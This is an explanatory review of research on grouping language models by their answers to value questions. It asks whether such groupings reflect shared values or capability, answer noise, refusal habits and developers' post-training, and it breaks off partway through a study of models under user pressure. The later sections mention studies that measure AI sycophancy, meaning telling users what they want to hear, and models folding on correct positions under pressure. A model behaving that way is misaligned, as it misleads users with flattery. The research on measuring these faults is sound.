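# Do value-based groupings of language models reflect values, or capability and refusal habits?

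## How language models are grouped by their values

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers build it in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from books, articles and websites. In post-training, the developer adjusts it, often using human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. Researchers use "values" to mean the patterns in a model's answers to questions about right and wrong. In their review of psychological testing applied to models, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such words for regularities in output and make no claim about whether models have an inner life.

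In recent years, researchers have asked many models the same value questions, measured how similar their answers are, and grouped the models accordingly. Readers often infer that models in the same group share values. Several studies also report that models' answers become more similar as the models become larger or more capable. This convergence is often read as movement toward a single value system. Whether either interpretation is right depends a good deal on how researchers collect the answers, compare them, and form the groups.

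### From questions to a value profile

To group models by their values, researchers start with a fixed set of questions. Some teams use questionnaires written for people. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven such questionnaires, with 157 items in total, on personality, moral foundations, attitudes to social dominance and similar topics. Other teams write their own dilemmas. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, one for each of ten cultural regions of the world.

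Collecting answers takes more care with models than with people, because a model draws its text at random from a probability distribution and can answer the same question differently each time. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the whole battery five times in each of two languages. Researchers can skip the sampling if they have access to a model's token probabilities. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely a model was to end a sentence about, for example, divorce in a given country with "always justifiable" or "never justifiable", and averaged the difference over five such pairs of moral terms. OpenAI's chat models do not expose these probabilities, so the team asked them directly for a number between −1 and +1.

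Researchers then convert each model's answers into a value profile, a list of numbers that records either its answers to the fixed set of questions or preferences fitted to those answers. This step can discard a lot of detail. Shao and colleagues reduced 157 items to 20 averages. Rahman and Salam reduced 2,182 choices to ten shares, one per cultural region, so two models could in principle have identical profiles while choosing differently on every dilemma.

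### Forced choice and the Thurstonian model

A popular way to profile a model is to make it choose between two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them in pairs with the instruction to answer only "A" or "B". They ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the order of the options. Testing all 124,750 possible pairs would have been impractical, so an algorithm repeatedly selected the pairs that looked most evenly matched or that it had sampled least.

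To turn these choices into scores they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each event (roughly, how much the model favours it) as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each comparison draws one value from each curve, and the higher value wins. The probability that x beats y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

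where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6, and the kayak has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference in means is 1.0, the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is also 1.0, and Φ(1.0) is about 0.84. The model should pick the fall in poverty 84 times in 100. Double both standard deviations and the figure drops to 69, although the means have not moved. Fitting runs the other way: a program searches for the means and deviations that best reproduce the observed choices. The 500 means are the model's value profile.

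Swapping the options matters because models often favour one letter. Offered \$3,000 or a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the amount was \$10,000, and the car when it was \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as an expression of indifference, and averaging the two orders turns it into a 50–50 preference. Across many models, averaging also improved the fitted utilities' predictions of held-out choices. The car example supports their interpretation for GPT-4o, but for a weak model that answers "A" to nearly everything, averaging leaves a flat profile in which most of the remaining variation is noise.

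Fitting a single scale to a model's preferences also assumes that the model has only one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this and found that several rankings per model fit better. On comparisons of jokes, five of seven models showed more than one distinct ordering, and the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.64 to 3.49. If a model switches between two orderings from one sample to the next, a single fitted utility gives an average that may match neither.

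### From profiles to a tree

The researcher then needs a measure of how similar two models' profiles are. Cosine similarity multiplies the two profiles question by question, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the profiles' lengths (each length is the square root of the profile's summed squares). It is 1 when the profiles point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each profile's average from its entries. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two profiles, treated as points.

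The choice can change which models are neighbours. For example, three imaginary models might rate the acceptability of three acts on a five-point scale. The first rates them 1, 2 and 3. The second rates them 3, 4 and 5, which gives the same ranking with higher ratings. The third rates them 3, 2 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
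| First and second | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.46 |
| First and third | 0.71 | −1.00 | 2.83 |

The first model has a correlation of 1 with the second and -1 with the third, yet it is closer to the third by Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity correctly ranks the second model as more similar to the first, but it still gives the first and third a score of 0.71 because every rating is positive. Cosine also depends on where zero is set. For Thurstonian utilities, the zero point is a convention, because adding a constant to all of a model's means changes none of the predicted choices. If the analyst sets each model's average to zero, cosine and correlation are identical. The choice of measure can matter less in real data. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the closest pair under both cosine and correlation.

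Clustering then sorts the models so that profiles within a group are more alike than profiles in different groups. The usual method starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. Mohammadi and colleagues used 1 minus the correlation as the distance. Rahman and Salam used a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when one model often picks an answer that the other seldom picks.

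Once groups contain several models, the program also needs a rule for the distance between groups. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one model from each group. Suppose models W and X are 0.1 apart, Y and Z are 0.2 apart, and the four distances between the two pairs are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. W and X merge first, then Y and Z, and the two pairs merge at 0.65. A dendrogram is a tree diagram that shows the order of these merges, with each one drawn at its distance. Cutting the tree at 0.4 gives two groups, while cutting it at 0.15 gives three.

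Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any data, even random numbers, so a dendrogram is not evidence that distinct groups exist. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models by the distribution of a single output token, and a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But cutting the tree into 19 groups barely recovered the families, scoring 0.023 on an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match. The low score is partly due to the labels, which put 17 unrelated models together as "other". Even so, close pairs in a tree are more reliable than large blocks.

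### Family trees without value questions

Trees of this kind were first used to find out which models descend from which, rather than to compare their values. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) did this with a method from population genetics. They took 128 lines of mathematical text, cut each off partway, and sampled every model's continuation 32 times. They also used a second set of lines from computer code. They treated each cut-off line as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene. Because models divide words into tokens differently, they compared only the first four characters of each continuation. They measured the similarity between models with a formula from genetics that has the form of a cosine, and used the negative logarithm of the similarity as the distance. They then drew the trees using neighbour joining, a standard procedure in biology.

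For five descendants of Mistral 7B whose makers had disclosed their ancestry, the tree built on mathematical text matched the true one. The tree built on code had the right branches but the wrong root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the trees largely recovered the known families. Some of the mixing between families matched shared training data. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model sat near one another despite coming from different developers, and all three had trained on versions of the same web crawl.

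Yax and colleagues then tested whether the same distances could predict ability. They fitted a regression from the distances to scores on six standard benchmarks, leaving out one family at a time and predicting its scores. Predicted and true scores correlated at 0.68 on average. The correlation within single families was 0.64, so the predictions reflected more than differences between families. Output similarity therefore carried information about both ancestry and ability. However, the prompts were mathematics and code, with no value questions. A link to ability is less surprising there than it would be for moral dilemmas, so the size of the effect for value questions needs to be measured separately.

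Later work has extended the family trees. *LLM DNA* (2025) also used neighbour joining, and its tree placed models roughly in order of release without access to the dates. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models on 10,000 shared prompts, using numerical summaries of whole responses. Families formed coherent clusters, and the distances between families shrank over time. Value studies report similar patterns, so they need to show that values contribute to them.

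### What else can bring two profiles together

A confound is a third variable that produces or hides a pattern which is then attributed to values. The most obvious one is general capability. Models that understand a dilemma and know the relevant facts may agree for that reason alone, while a model that misreads the question answers differently. Capability can easily affect answers to the country questions of Mohammadi and colleagues, since a good answer about the morality of divorce in a given country takes knowledge of that country as well as a view on divorce.

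Answer noise can also make models with the same values look different. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that recurs when the measurement is repeated. If two models had identical preferences but each profile had a reliability of 0.5, the measured profiles would correlate at only about 0.5. If larger models differed from smaller ones only in answering more consistently, their values would therefore appear to have converged.

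Response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question, such as choosing the first option or giving high ratings throughout, like the generous model in the table. Verbosity matters when models write freely, because longer answers mention more considerations for a scorer to count. Intense safety training can push models from rival developers towards the same guarded phrases, and light safety training can leave two models from the same developer answering very differently.

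Refusals are the last of these. In the study by Shao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no usable answer to about 38% of the items after up to five attempts at each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed on only about 2%. These failures include refusals, formatting errors and statements that a question does not apply to an AI. The main clustering used both the scores and the pattern of unanswered items, and that pattern alone identified which of the nine models was answering in roughly 67 to 78% of cases. The way a study codes refusals can therefore change a model's position in the clustering tree.

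*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) included evasiveness when it clustered 19 models. It used three measures of the emotional tone of answers about post-Soviet people, places and events, plus the rate of generic answers. The groups followed that rate closely, partly because it was one of the inputs. But they still differed in emotional intensity when the generic answers were removed, so evasion does not fully explain the differences between them.

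### Confound or mediator

Subtracting capability and looking at what remains is right only if capability is a confound. It may instead be a mediator, a step in the chain by which a cause has its effect. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the textbook example of confounding. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and cancer, so the two go together, but scrubbing smokers' hands would not affect cancer rates. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of mediation, in which income and social position affect diet, and diet affects the heart. Someone who compared only people with the same diet would find a weaker link between poverty and heart disease, but would be wrong to conclude that poverty had done less harm.

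Capability could be either a confounder or a mediator. More training may make a model better at reading questions and more consistent in its answers, so that value profiles converge while the underlying preferences stay as different as they were. Or a more capable model may work out consequences that a weaker one misses, and its preferences may change as a result. In the second case capability produces a real convergence, and residualizing (keeping only the part of each value score that capability does not predict) would remove some of what is being studied. Schuler and colleagues stress that statistics alone generally cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder, so the analyst has to bring a causal account from outside.

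Researchers disagree about what models in the same group share. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models grow more alike. They argue that the models share values, probably because they learned from overlapping text. Others point to the developer, whose choices in post-training may give its models a recognisable set of values. Sceptics argue that the models share a level of ability, or habits about when to commit to an answer and when to decline.

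## The case that larger models come to share values

On this view, models resemble each other because they come to share values as they become more capable. Small models answer value questions almost at random, but as models become more capable, their choices settle into a stable order of preference that is much the same across developers. Mazeika and colleagues made the fullest case for this in February 2025. Three studies from 2026 offer further support, although they measure different things and do not all test the effect of size.

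### Coherence as evidence of values

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's answers form a coherent set of preferences. If the model only repeated scattered opinions from its training text, its answers to unrelated questions would have no particular reason to fit together. In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can then reproduce the whole ranking.

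Mazeika and colleagues put pairs from their 500 outcomes, in both orders, to 18 open and 5 proprietary models. For each model, they used 8,965 pairs to fit a mean and a deviation for the utility of each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, and 50.3% of the choices of a simulated model that picked "A" or "B" at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

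More capable models also did better on tests that go beyond ranking. One test used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model assigns a utility of 1.0 to \$100 and −0.2 to nothing, a coherent agent should give the lottery a utility of 0.4. The gap between the models' utilities for lotteries and these expected values shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. Another test asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the forced choices partly predicted what they wrote freely.

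Some evidence also comes from inside the models. The team trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the probes did little better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

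These results make it hard to dismiss a large model's preferences as noise, but they are weaker evidence that the preferences belong to the model in any deep sense. People consistently prefer \$5,000 to a coffee mug in what they write, so a good imitator of human writing would also produce a coherent ranking. In its own work on politics, the team had a model answer as particular American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A model can evidently produce very different rankings on request, so the utilities fitted without a persona describe its default behaviour as an assistant.

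Coherence also says nothing by itself about agreement. Two models could each have perfectly coherent preferences and want opposite things.

### Utilities that grow alike

Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models and arranged the results in a grid ordered by MMLU score. Similarity was greater between models with higher scores. This method compares the models directly with each other, without using a human benchmark.

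Mazeika and colleagues also measured how much models of similar ability disagree. For each model, they took the four others with the closest MMLU scores and calculated the standard deviation of the five utilities for each outcome. For example, if the five models gave the kayak utilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the standard deviation would be about 0.1. They then averaged the standard deviations over all the outcomes to get one figure for each model. They report that this figure correlated with MMLU score at −0.976.

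That relationship is very tight, partly because of the method. Models next to each other in the ranking share most of their neighbours, so the points on the graph are averages over overlapping groups, which smooths out much of the variation. The direction of the trend is more informative than the size of the correlation. Inconsistent answers from weak models would also widen the spread at the low end, and the team report no correction for noise.

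The published grid has 21 models from four developers (Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI). It omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, which are on the team's list of models. Three of the six models with the highest MMLU scores belong to Meta's Llama 3 series, so some of the similarity among the top models could come from their being in the same family. But the other three are two OpenAI models and one from Alibaba, and the team report that the pattern holds across model families.

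In a separate experiment on politics, the team collected preferences over 150 American policy proposals from the models and from more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. They mapped the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which profiles differ most. Most of the models sat close together, while the politicians spread out along a left–right line, so the questions could separate different outlooks, at least as a language model portrays them.

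Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores have more similar utilities. They often describe this as a trend of "scale", but their grid sorts models by score, and a smaller model can rank above a larger one. Llama 2 13B ranks below Gemma 2 2B, a newer model with about a fifth as many parameters. Larger models usually have higher scores, but better training raises scores too.

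Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with comparing utilities across models. Each outcome describes a change from some starting point, which the prompt does not specify. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured might put a low value on news of a cure. The researchers say they saw little distortion from this in practice, but they suggest that a common baseline would strengthen the convergence analysis in particular.

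### The pre-training explanation

Mazeika and colleagues think the most likely cause of convergence is overlapping pre-training data. Other research has found that large models come to represent facts about the world in similar ways, and the team suggests the same may happen with evaluations. A model that learns to predict human text has to learn what people welcome and dread. The better models learn this from the same text, the more similar their evaluations should become.

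The explanation accounts for similarity between models from companies that do not share their post-training methods. It also explains why agreement should rise with ability, since weaker models absorb less of the common pattern. The resulting preferences would still matter under this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues accept that someone could call the trend a training data bias, but argue that biases matter more when they form a coherent ranking that guides a model's choices.

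They present it as a hypothesis, however, and none of their experiments tests it. A direct test would compare models that had the same post-training but were pre-trained on different text, or look for convergence in models that had only been pre-trained. All the models they list are chat models, which have also been post-trained. Developers' aims at that stage also overlap, since nearly all of them want a helpful and inoffensive assistant.

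### Larger models and the Moral Machine

A second line of evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), which covers a much wider range of model sizes. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, on similar dilemmas. Some configurations were the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off. Most received 10,000 dilemmas, and the slower reasoning models received 5,000.

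The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, social status and number, and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto estimated how much each factor changed the probability that a model would spare a group when everything else stayed the same. If a model spared a group 65% of the time when its members were young and 35% when they were elderly, the effect of age would be 0.30. The nine effects make up the model's value profile. Takemoto measured the Euclidean distance between each model's profile and the average human profile.

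The distance fell as models grew, according to the formula

D ∝ S^−0.10

where D is the distance from human judgments and S is the number of parameters. The formula accounted for half of the variation between configurations (R² = 0.50). An exponent of −0.10 is a slow rate of improvement. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance takes a model roughly 1,000 times larger. The trend survived when Takemoto allowed each model family to have its own starting level and slope, with the exponent changing only to −0.12.

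Takemoto also judged from the graph that large models showed less scatter around the trend. Larger models may be approaching a common moral profile that reflects their training data, or, as Takemoto points out, they may only be more consistent, without sharing a value system. A model that chose at random would show zero for all nine effects. One that chose at random half the time, and otherwise agreed with the human average, would show every effect at half strength. As its random answers became rarer, it would move closer to the human profile even though its underlying preferences had not changed.

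This result is also difficult to use as evidence of convergence because Takemoto measured how far each model was from humans but did not report how far the models were from one another. Two models that are each 0.5 from the human profile may be identical, or may lie on opposite sides of it and be 1.0 apart. If both grow tenfold and move to about 0.4 from the profile, the maximum distance between them falls to about 0.8, but they could still end up further apart than they started. Takemoto has published the nine effects for every configuration, so anyone could calculate the distances between models.

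### Ten leading models, almost one profile

The most striking agreement comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which compared models directly. The study turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different one of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence, achievement or tradition. The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is widely used in research on human values.

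In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She could insist on her right as a parent to be consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on how much the child will enjoy the day, or remind him of the family's traditions.

Huang and colleagues tested ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. A model's profile was the share of its choices that went to each of the ten values, less the 10% expected by chance. Every pair of profiles had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 human participants, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' country of origin made almost no difference. The topic mattered more. The models' answers about relationships and ethics formed one group, and their answers on the other three topics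 formed another.

The contrast with people is partly due to the amount of data. Most models answered 75,000 queries each, counting five wordings of every prompt, so chance had very little effect on their profiles. The human participants answered about 107 questions each, and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. The team calculated that a person's score on a single value could be off by as much as 15 percentage points. Some, but probably not all, of the variation between people must therefore be sampling error.

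Ten averages can hide disagreement on individual dilemmas, as Rahman and Salam's regional shares can. The options may also lead people and models to similar choices, if the action that expresses benevolence usually sounds like better advice than the one that expresses power. The human results are consistent with this. Individuals varied widely, but the average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99. So the models may agree with one another largely because they all recognise the advice that most people would consider sensible. Someone who thinks the models share values could reply that reliably choosing such advice is a good part of having ordinary human values.

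The study also compared these choices with a standard questionnaire, which asks how closely a person resembles each of 40 short descriptions. Nine of the ten models again gave similar answers, with correlations above 0.85, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the rest averaged 0.70. But the two tests produced different orders of priorities, with a correlation of only 0.32 between the values in the models' questionnaire answers and those in their dilemma choices.

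This weakens the idea that the models have converged on one value system, because it is unclear which of the two orders that system would be, but it does not refute the idea. The figure for people was 0.41, and few would conclude from it that people have no values. People's stated values often differ from what they would advise in a particular case.

Huang and colleagues credit the agreement to alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models behave in line with human values. This differs from the cause Mazeika and colleagues propose, and Huang and colleagues did not test it either. Their study also cannot show an effect of scale, because all ten models were leading ones at or near the time of the experiment. It shows that leading models are alike, but not whether smaller ones are less so.

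### At the edge of human values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes and beliefs. They put 150,000 queries to each model and placed models and people in the same ten-dimensional space, again using Schwartz's values. They sorted the human respondents into five types, of which the largest was the "Curious Idealist" (37.1% of the sample) and the smallest was the "Dynamic Challenger" (10.5%). Dynamic Challengers scored unusually high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

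On a two-dimensional map of this space, the models sat close together at the edge of the human population. The large commercial models formed the tightest clusters, and most were closest to the Dynamic Challenger. Small open models were more spread out. Zhang and colleagues compare training to crystallisation, saying it condenses a wide variety of human values into a narrow, idealised core.

Their figures for individual models only partly support this picture. They list 12 models as closed, although two, from DeepSeek and Kimi, have public weights. The ten models listed as open have 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the comparison is really between large and small models. Nine of the 12 large models are closest to the Dynamic Challenger, but six of those nine are versions of OpenAI's GPT. Six of the ten small models are closest to a different type, the "Quiet Conformist", and the rest are split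 between two others. The small models are somewhat more scattered by this measure, but most of them also share a closest type.

Large models were between 0.536 and 1.505 from the average human profile, and small models between 0.410 and 1.146. The large models' range is wider, which is not what we would expect if they formed a single compact core. These distances also measure only how far each model is from people. The evidence that models are close to one another comes mainly from the map, which reduces ten dimensions to two and can make clusters look tighter or more separate than they are.

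The study also seems to contradict Takemoto's finding that larger models were closer to the human average in the Moral Machine dilemmas. Here the large models were, on average, further from it than the small ones. The tests differ in many ways, but the results of Huang and colleagues suggest one explanation. They found that models put the ten values in nearly the same order as people did, but with more extreme scores. Such exaggeration increases Euclidean distance without lowering correlation, so a model can share human priorities and still be far from the human average. For the same reason, distance from humans is a poor substitute for a direct comparison between models.

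### Size or training

Even if the most capable models do agree, size may not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues followed several model families over successive releases, including versions of Qwen and Llama that stayed at 7 or 8 billion parameters. In both families, the answers of later models formed denser clusters than those of earlier ones, so newer training had made each model's values more concentrated with almost no change in size. This finding concerns the consistency of single models, but it shows that a pattern often credited to scale can appear without it.

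Models of this size from different developers also show some agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B were all closest to the Quiet Conformist. Sharing the nearest of five types is a loose form of similarity, and Tencent's Hunyuan 7B was closest to another type. Still, the three models that matched were not especially large.

Takemoto's results give stronger support to size as the explanation. Once the analysis included parameter count, a model's release date did not help predict its distance from human judgments. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for training methods to change. Extended reasoning brought models closer to the human average, by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters and about 9% for one with 100 billion, according to the fitted formula. A small model could therefore close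 some of its gap with larger ones by working through a dilemma before answering.

Post-training also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the answers more concentrated in all three pairs of models they mapped. It also moved the average profile, in a direction that depended on the developer. In early Llama models, the shift pointed well away from the human average, while in Qwen models it pointed almost straight towards it. Overlapping pre-training data may give models a common starting point, but it cannot explain why tuning then moves them in different directions.

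## The case that each developer's models have their own values

If post-training changes models in ways that depend on the developer, groups of similar models may reflect the companies that trained them. On this view, overlapping training text gives all models broadly similar values, and post-training adds a recognisable pattern. Each company writes its own guidelines for its assistant and chooses its own example answers. If it reuses these from one model to the next, its models should resemble one another even when they differ in size and age.

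The developer view is compatible with a good deal of agreement across companies. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that AI agents built on different models largely share one value profile, with a few departures specific to particular models. If the developer view is right, models from the same company should depart from the shared profile in similar ways.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows that post-training can at least create different patterns of answers. The researchers took four base models, which had only been pre-trained, and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. When the researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations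 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model towards the better-rated of two answers, usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly expressed the same values.

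### Moral judgments by developer

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 finished models from six developers. It used moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which traces moral judgments to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis gave the models 116 short scenes, most of them describing a violation of one of these foundations. In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers (fairness). In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty). The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes.

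On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Kirgis used principal component analysis to plot the models in two dimensions, and models from the same developer tended to appear close together. Differences over loyalty accounted for most of the horizontal spread. All of OpenAI's models except the old GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a group on one side of the plot, and the company's models were especially lenient about disloyalty.

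The plot also showed that, for almost every developer, larger and more capable models sat further from the human average in a similar direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. This makes the groups harder to interpret, because a company whose models were mostly recent would look distinctive for that reason alone.

Kirgis judged the grouping by eye and did not test it against chance. He also calculated average ratings from token probabilities for xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, but averaged ten separate answers for the rest. This difference is unlikely to explain the OpenAI group, since xAI's models were scored the same way as most of OpenAI's but fell outside that group, closer to the human average. Kirgis thinks the groups are consistent with an effect of post-training, but says the study cannot identify which stage produced them. He suggests that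 loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

### A family tree with one odd pair

Rahman and Salam built a tree from their 2,182 cultural dilemmas. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, so the differences between them were differences of degree. The distance between two models was

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ (P_c − Q_c) × ln(P_c / Q_c)

where P_c and Q_c are the shares of the two models' choices that went to cultural region c, and the sum runs over all ten regions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Nordic answer 30.6% of the time, the most of any model, and Cohere's Command R chose it 16.1% of the time, the least. The Nordic answers alone therefore add ½ × 0.145 × ln(1.90), or about 0.047, to the distance between them.

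Models from the same family were mostly much closer than that. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 were 0.0033 apart, and Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 were 0.0103 apart. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 were further apart, at 0.0398. But Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were only 0.0032 apart, as close as the two Llamas. If every choice were an independent draw, two copies of a single model would differ by about 0.004 by chance, so this measure would not distinguish Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 from two copies of the same model.

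Their training offers a possible explanation, although Rahman and Salam did not test it. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, write that most of Phi-4's training data was synthetic, and they describe GPT-4o as its teacher. GPT-4.1 is a later model from the same company as GPT-4o. Bhatia and colleagues suspect something similar in their WildChat result, where their Llama model may have picked up its neutrality from GPT-3.5's answers. If they are right, one company's training can influence another company's model.

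Geography mattered much less than the developer. Both main branches of the tree contained American and Chinese models, with Qwen in one and DeepSeek in the other. This does not support the idea that models mainly reflect the culture of their home country.

### When values conflict

Models from different developers might differ most when a request forces them to put one value ahead of another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to meet with the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

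Twelve models answered the requests, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The team selected 43,960 requests on which the scores varied widely, and had Claude 4 Opus name the values that distinguished each model's answers. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's for efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok for emotional depth. The models did not divide by company on other values, including business effectiveness and social equity, although one model could express business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as another. The team suspect that developers pay less attention to these values in training.

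The results probably overstate the differences between companies, because the team kept only the requests that divided the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had more than one model in the study, so the evidence that a company's models share values comes from those two. Even so, models from the same company often disagreed. The team found 26,295 requests that strongly divided OpenAI's five models, and 20,790 that strongly divided Anthropic's. Claude also did the labelling, using categories that came from conversations with Claude, which may have made Claude's own values easier to spot.

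In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) had 18 models from six developers fill gaps in short passages by choosing from five graded options instead of writing free text. The passages covered 18 traits. On 14 of them, one end of the scale was a clear fault, such as overconfidence or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other four, such as whether a model leans for or against existing institutions, had no correct end.

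The developers ranked in a fairly consistent order across the 14 faults. Among the five developers with full data, Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest score on 13 faults, and Meta had the highest on 10. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when many rankings are unrelated, was 0.53. However, the faults overlap. Five are kinds of sycophancy, and two are the same trait with the scale reversed. Models from the same company also differed about as much as the companies did from one another. One small Llama model accounted for much of Meta's poor scores, while a larger Llama scored better on false balance (treating unequal evidence as equal) than every Claude model tested.

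A consistent order of developers on faults could simply mean that some companies make better models. Traits with no correct end are more informative about values. Bosnjakovic found no consistent order on those traits, but the view that each developer's models have their own values does not predict one. A company's models could be relatively hopeful about AI and relatively critical of institutions, and so rank high on one trait and low on the other. On three of the four traits, some pairs of developers differed by more than Bosnjakovic's minimum, including five of the ten pairs on economic inequality. However, the significance tests behind these differences overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat hundreds of answers from the same few models as independent.

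### Holding a position under pressure

Separating a developer's influence from a general trend is difficult in these studies, because companies also differ in how new and how capable their models are. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) addresses this problem best so far. It recorded both whether a model kept its position when a user pressured it and how it did so.

Parikh wrote nine scenes of four user messages each, and sent the same messages whatever the model replied. In one scene, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, a user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, then says their job is at risk. In a third, a user is about to quit work to become a day trader and wants encouragement. Parikh decided beforehand what position the model should keep in each scene, and counted the model as having "folded" if it gave up that position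 in any reply.

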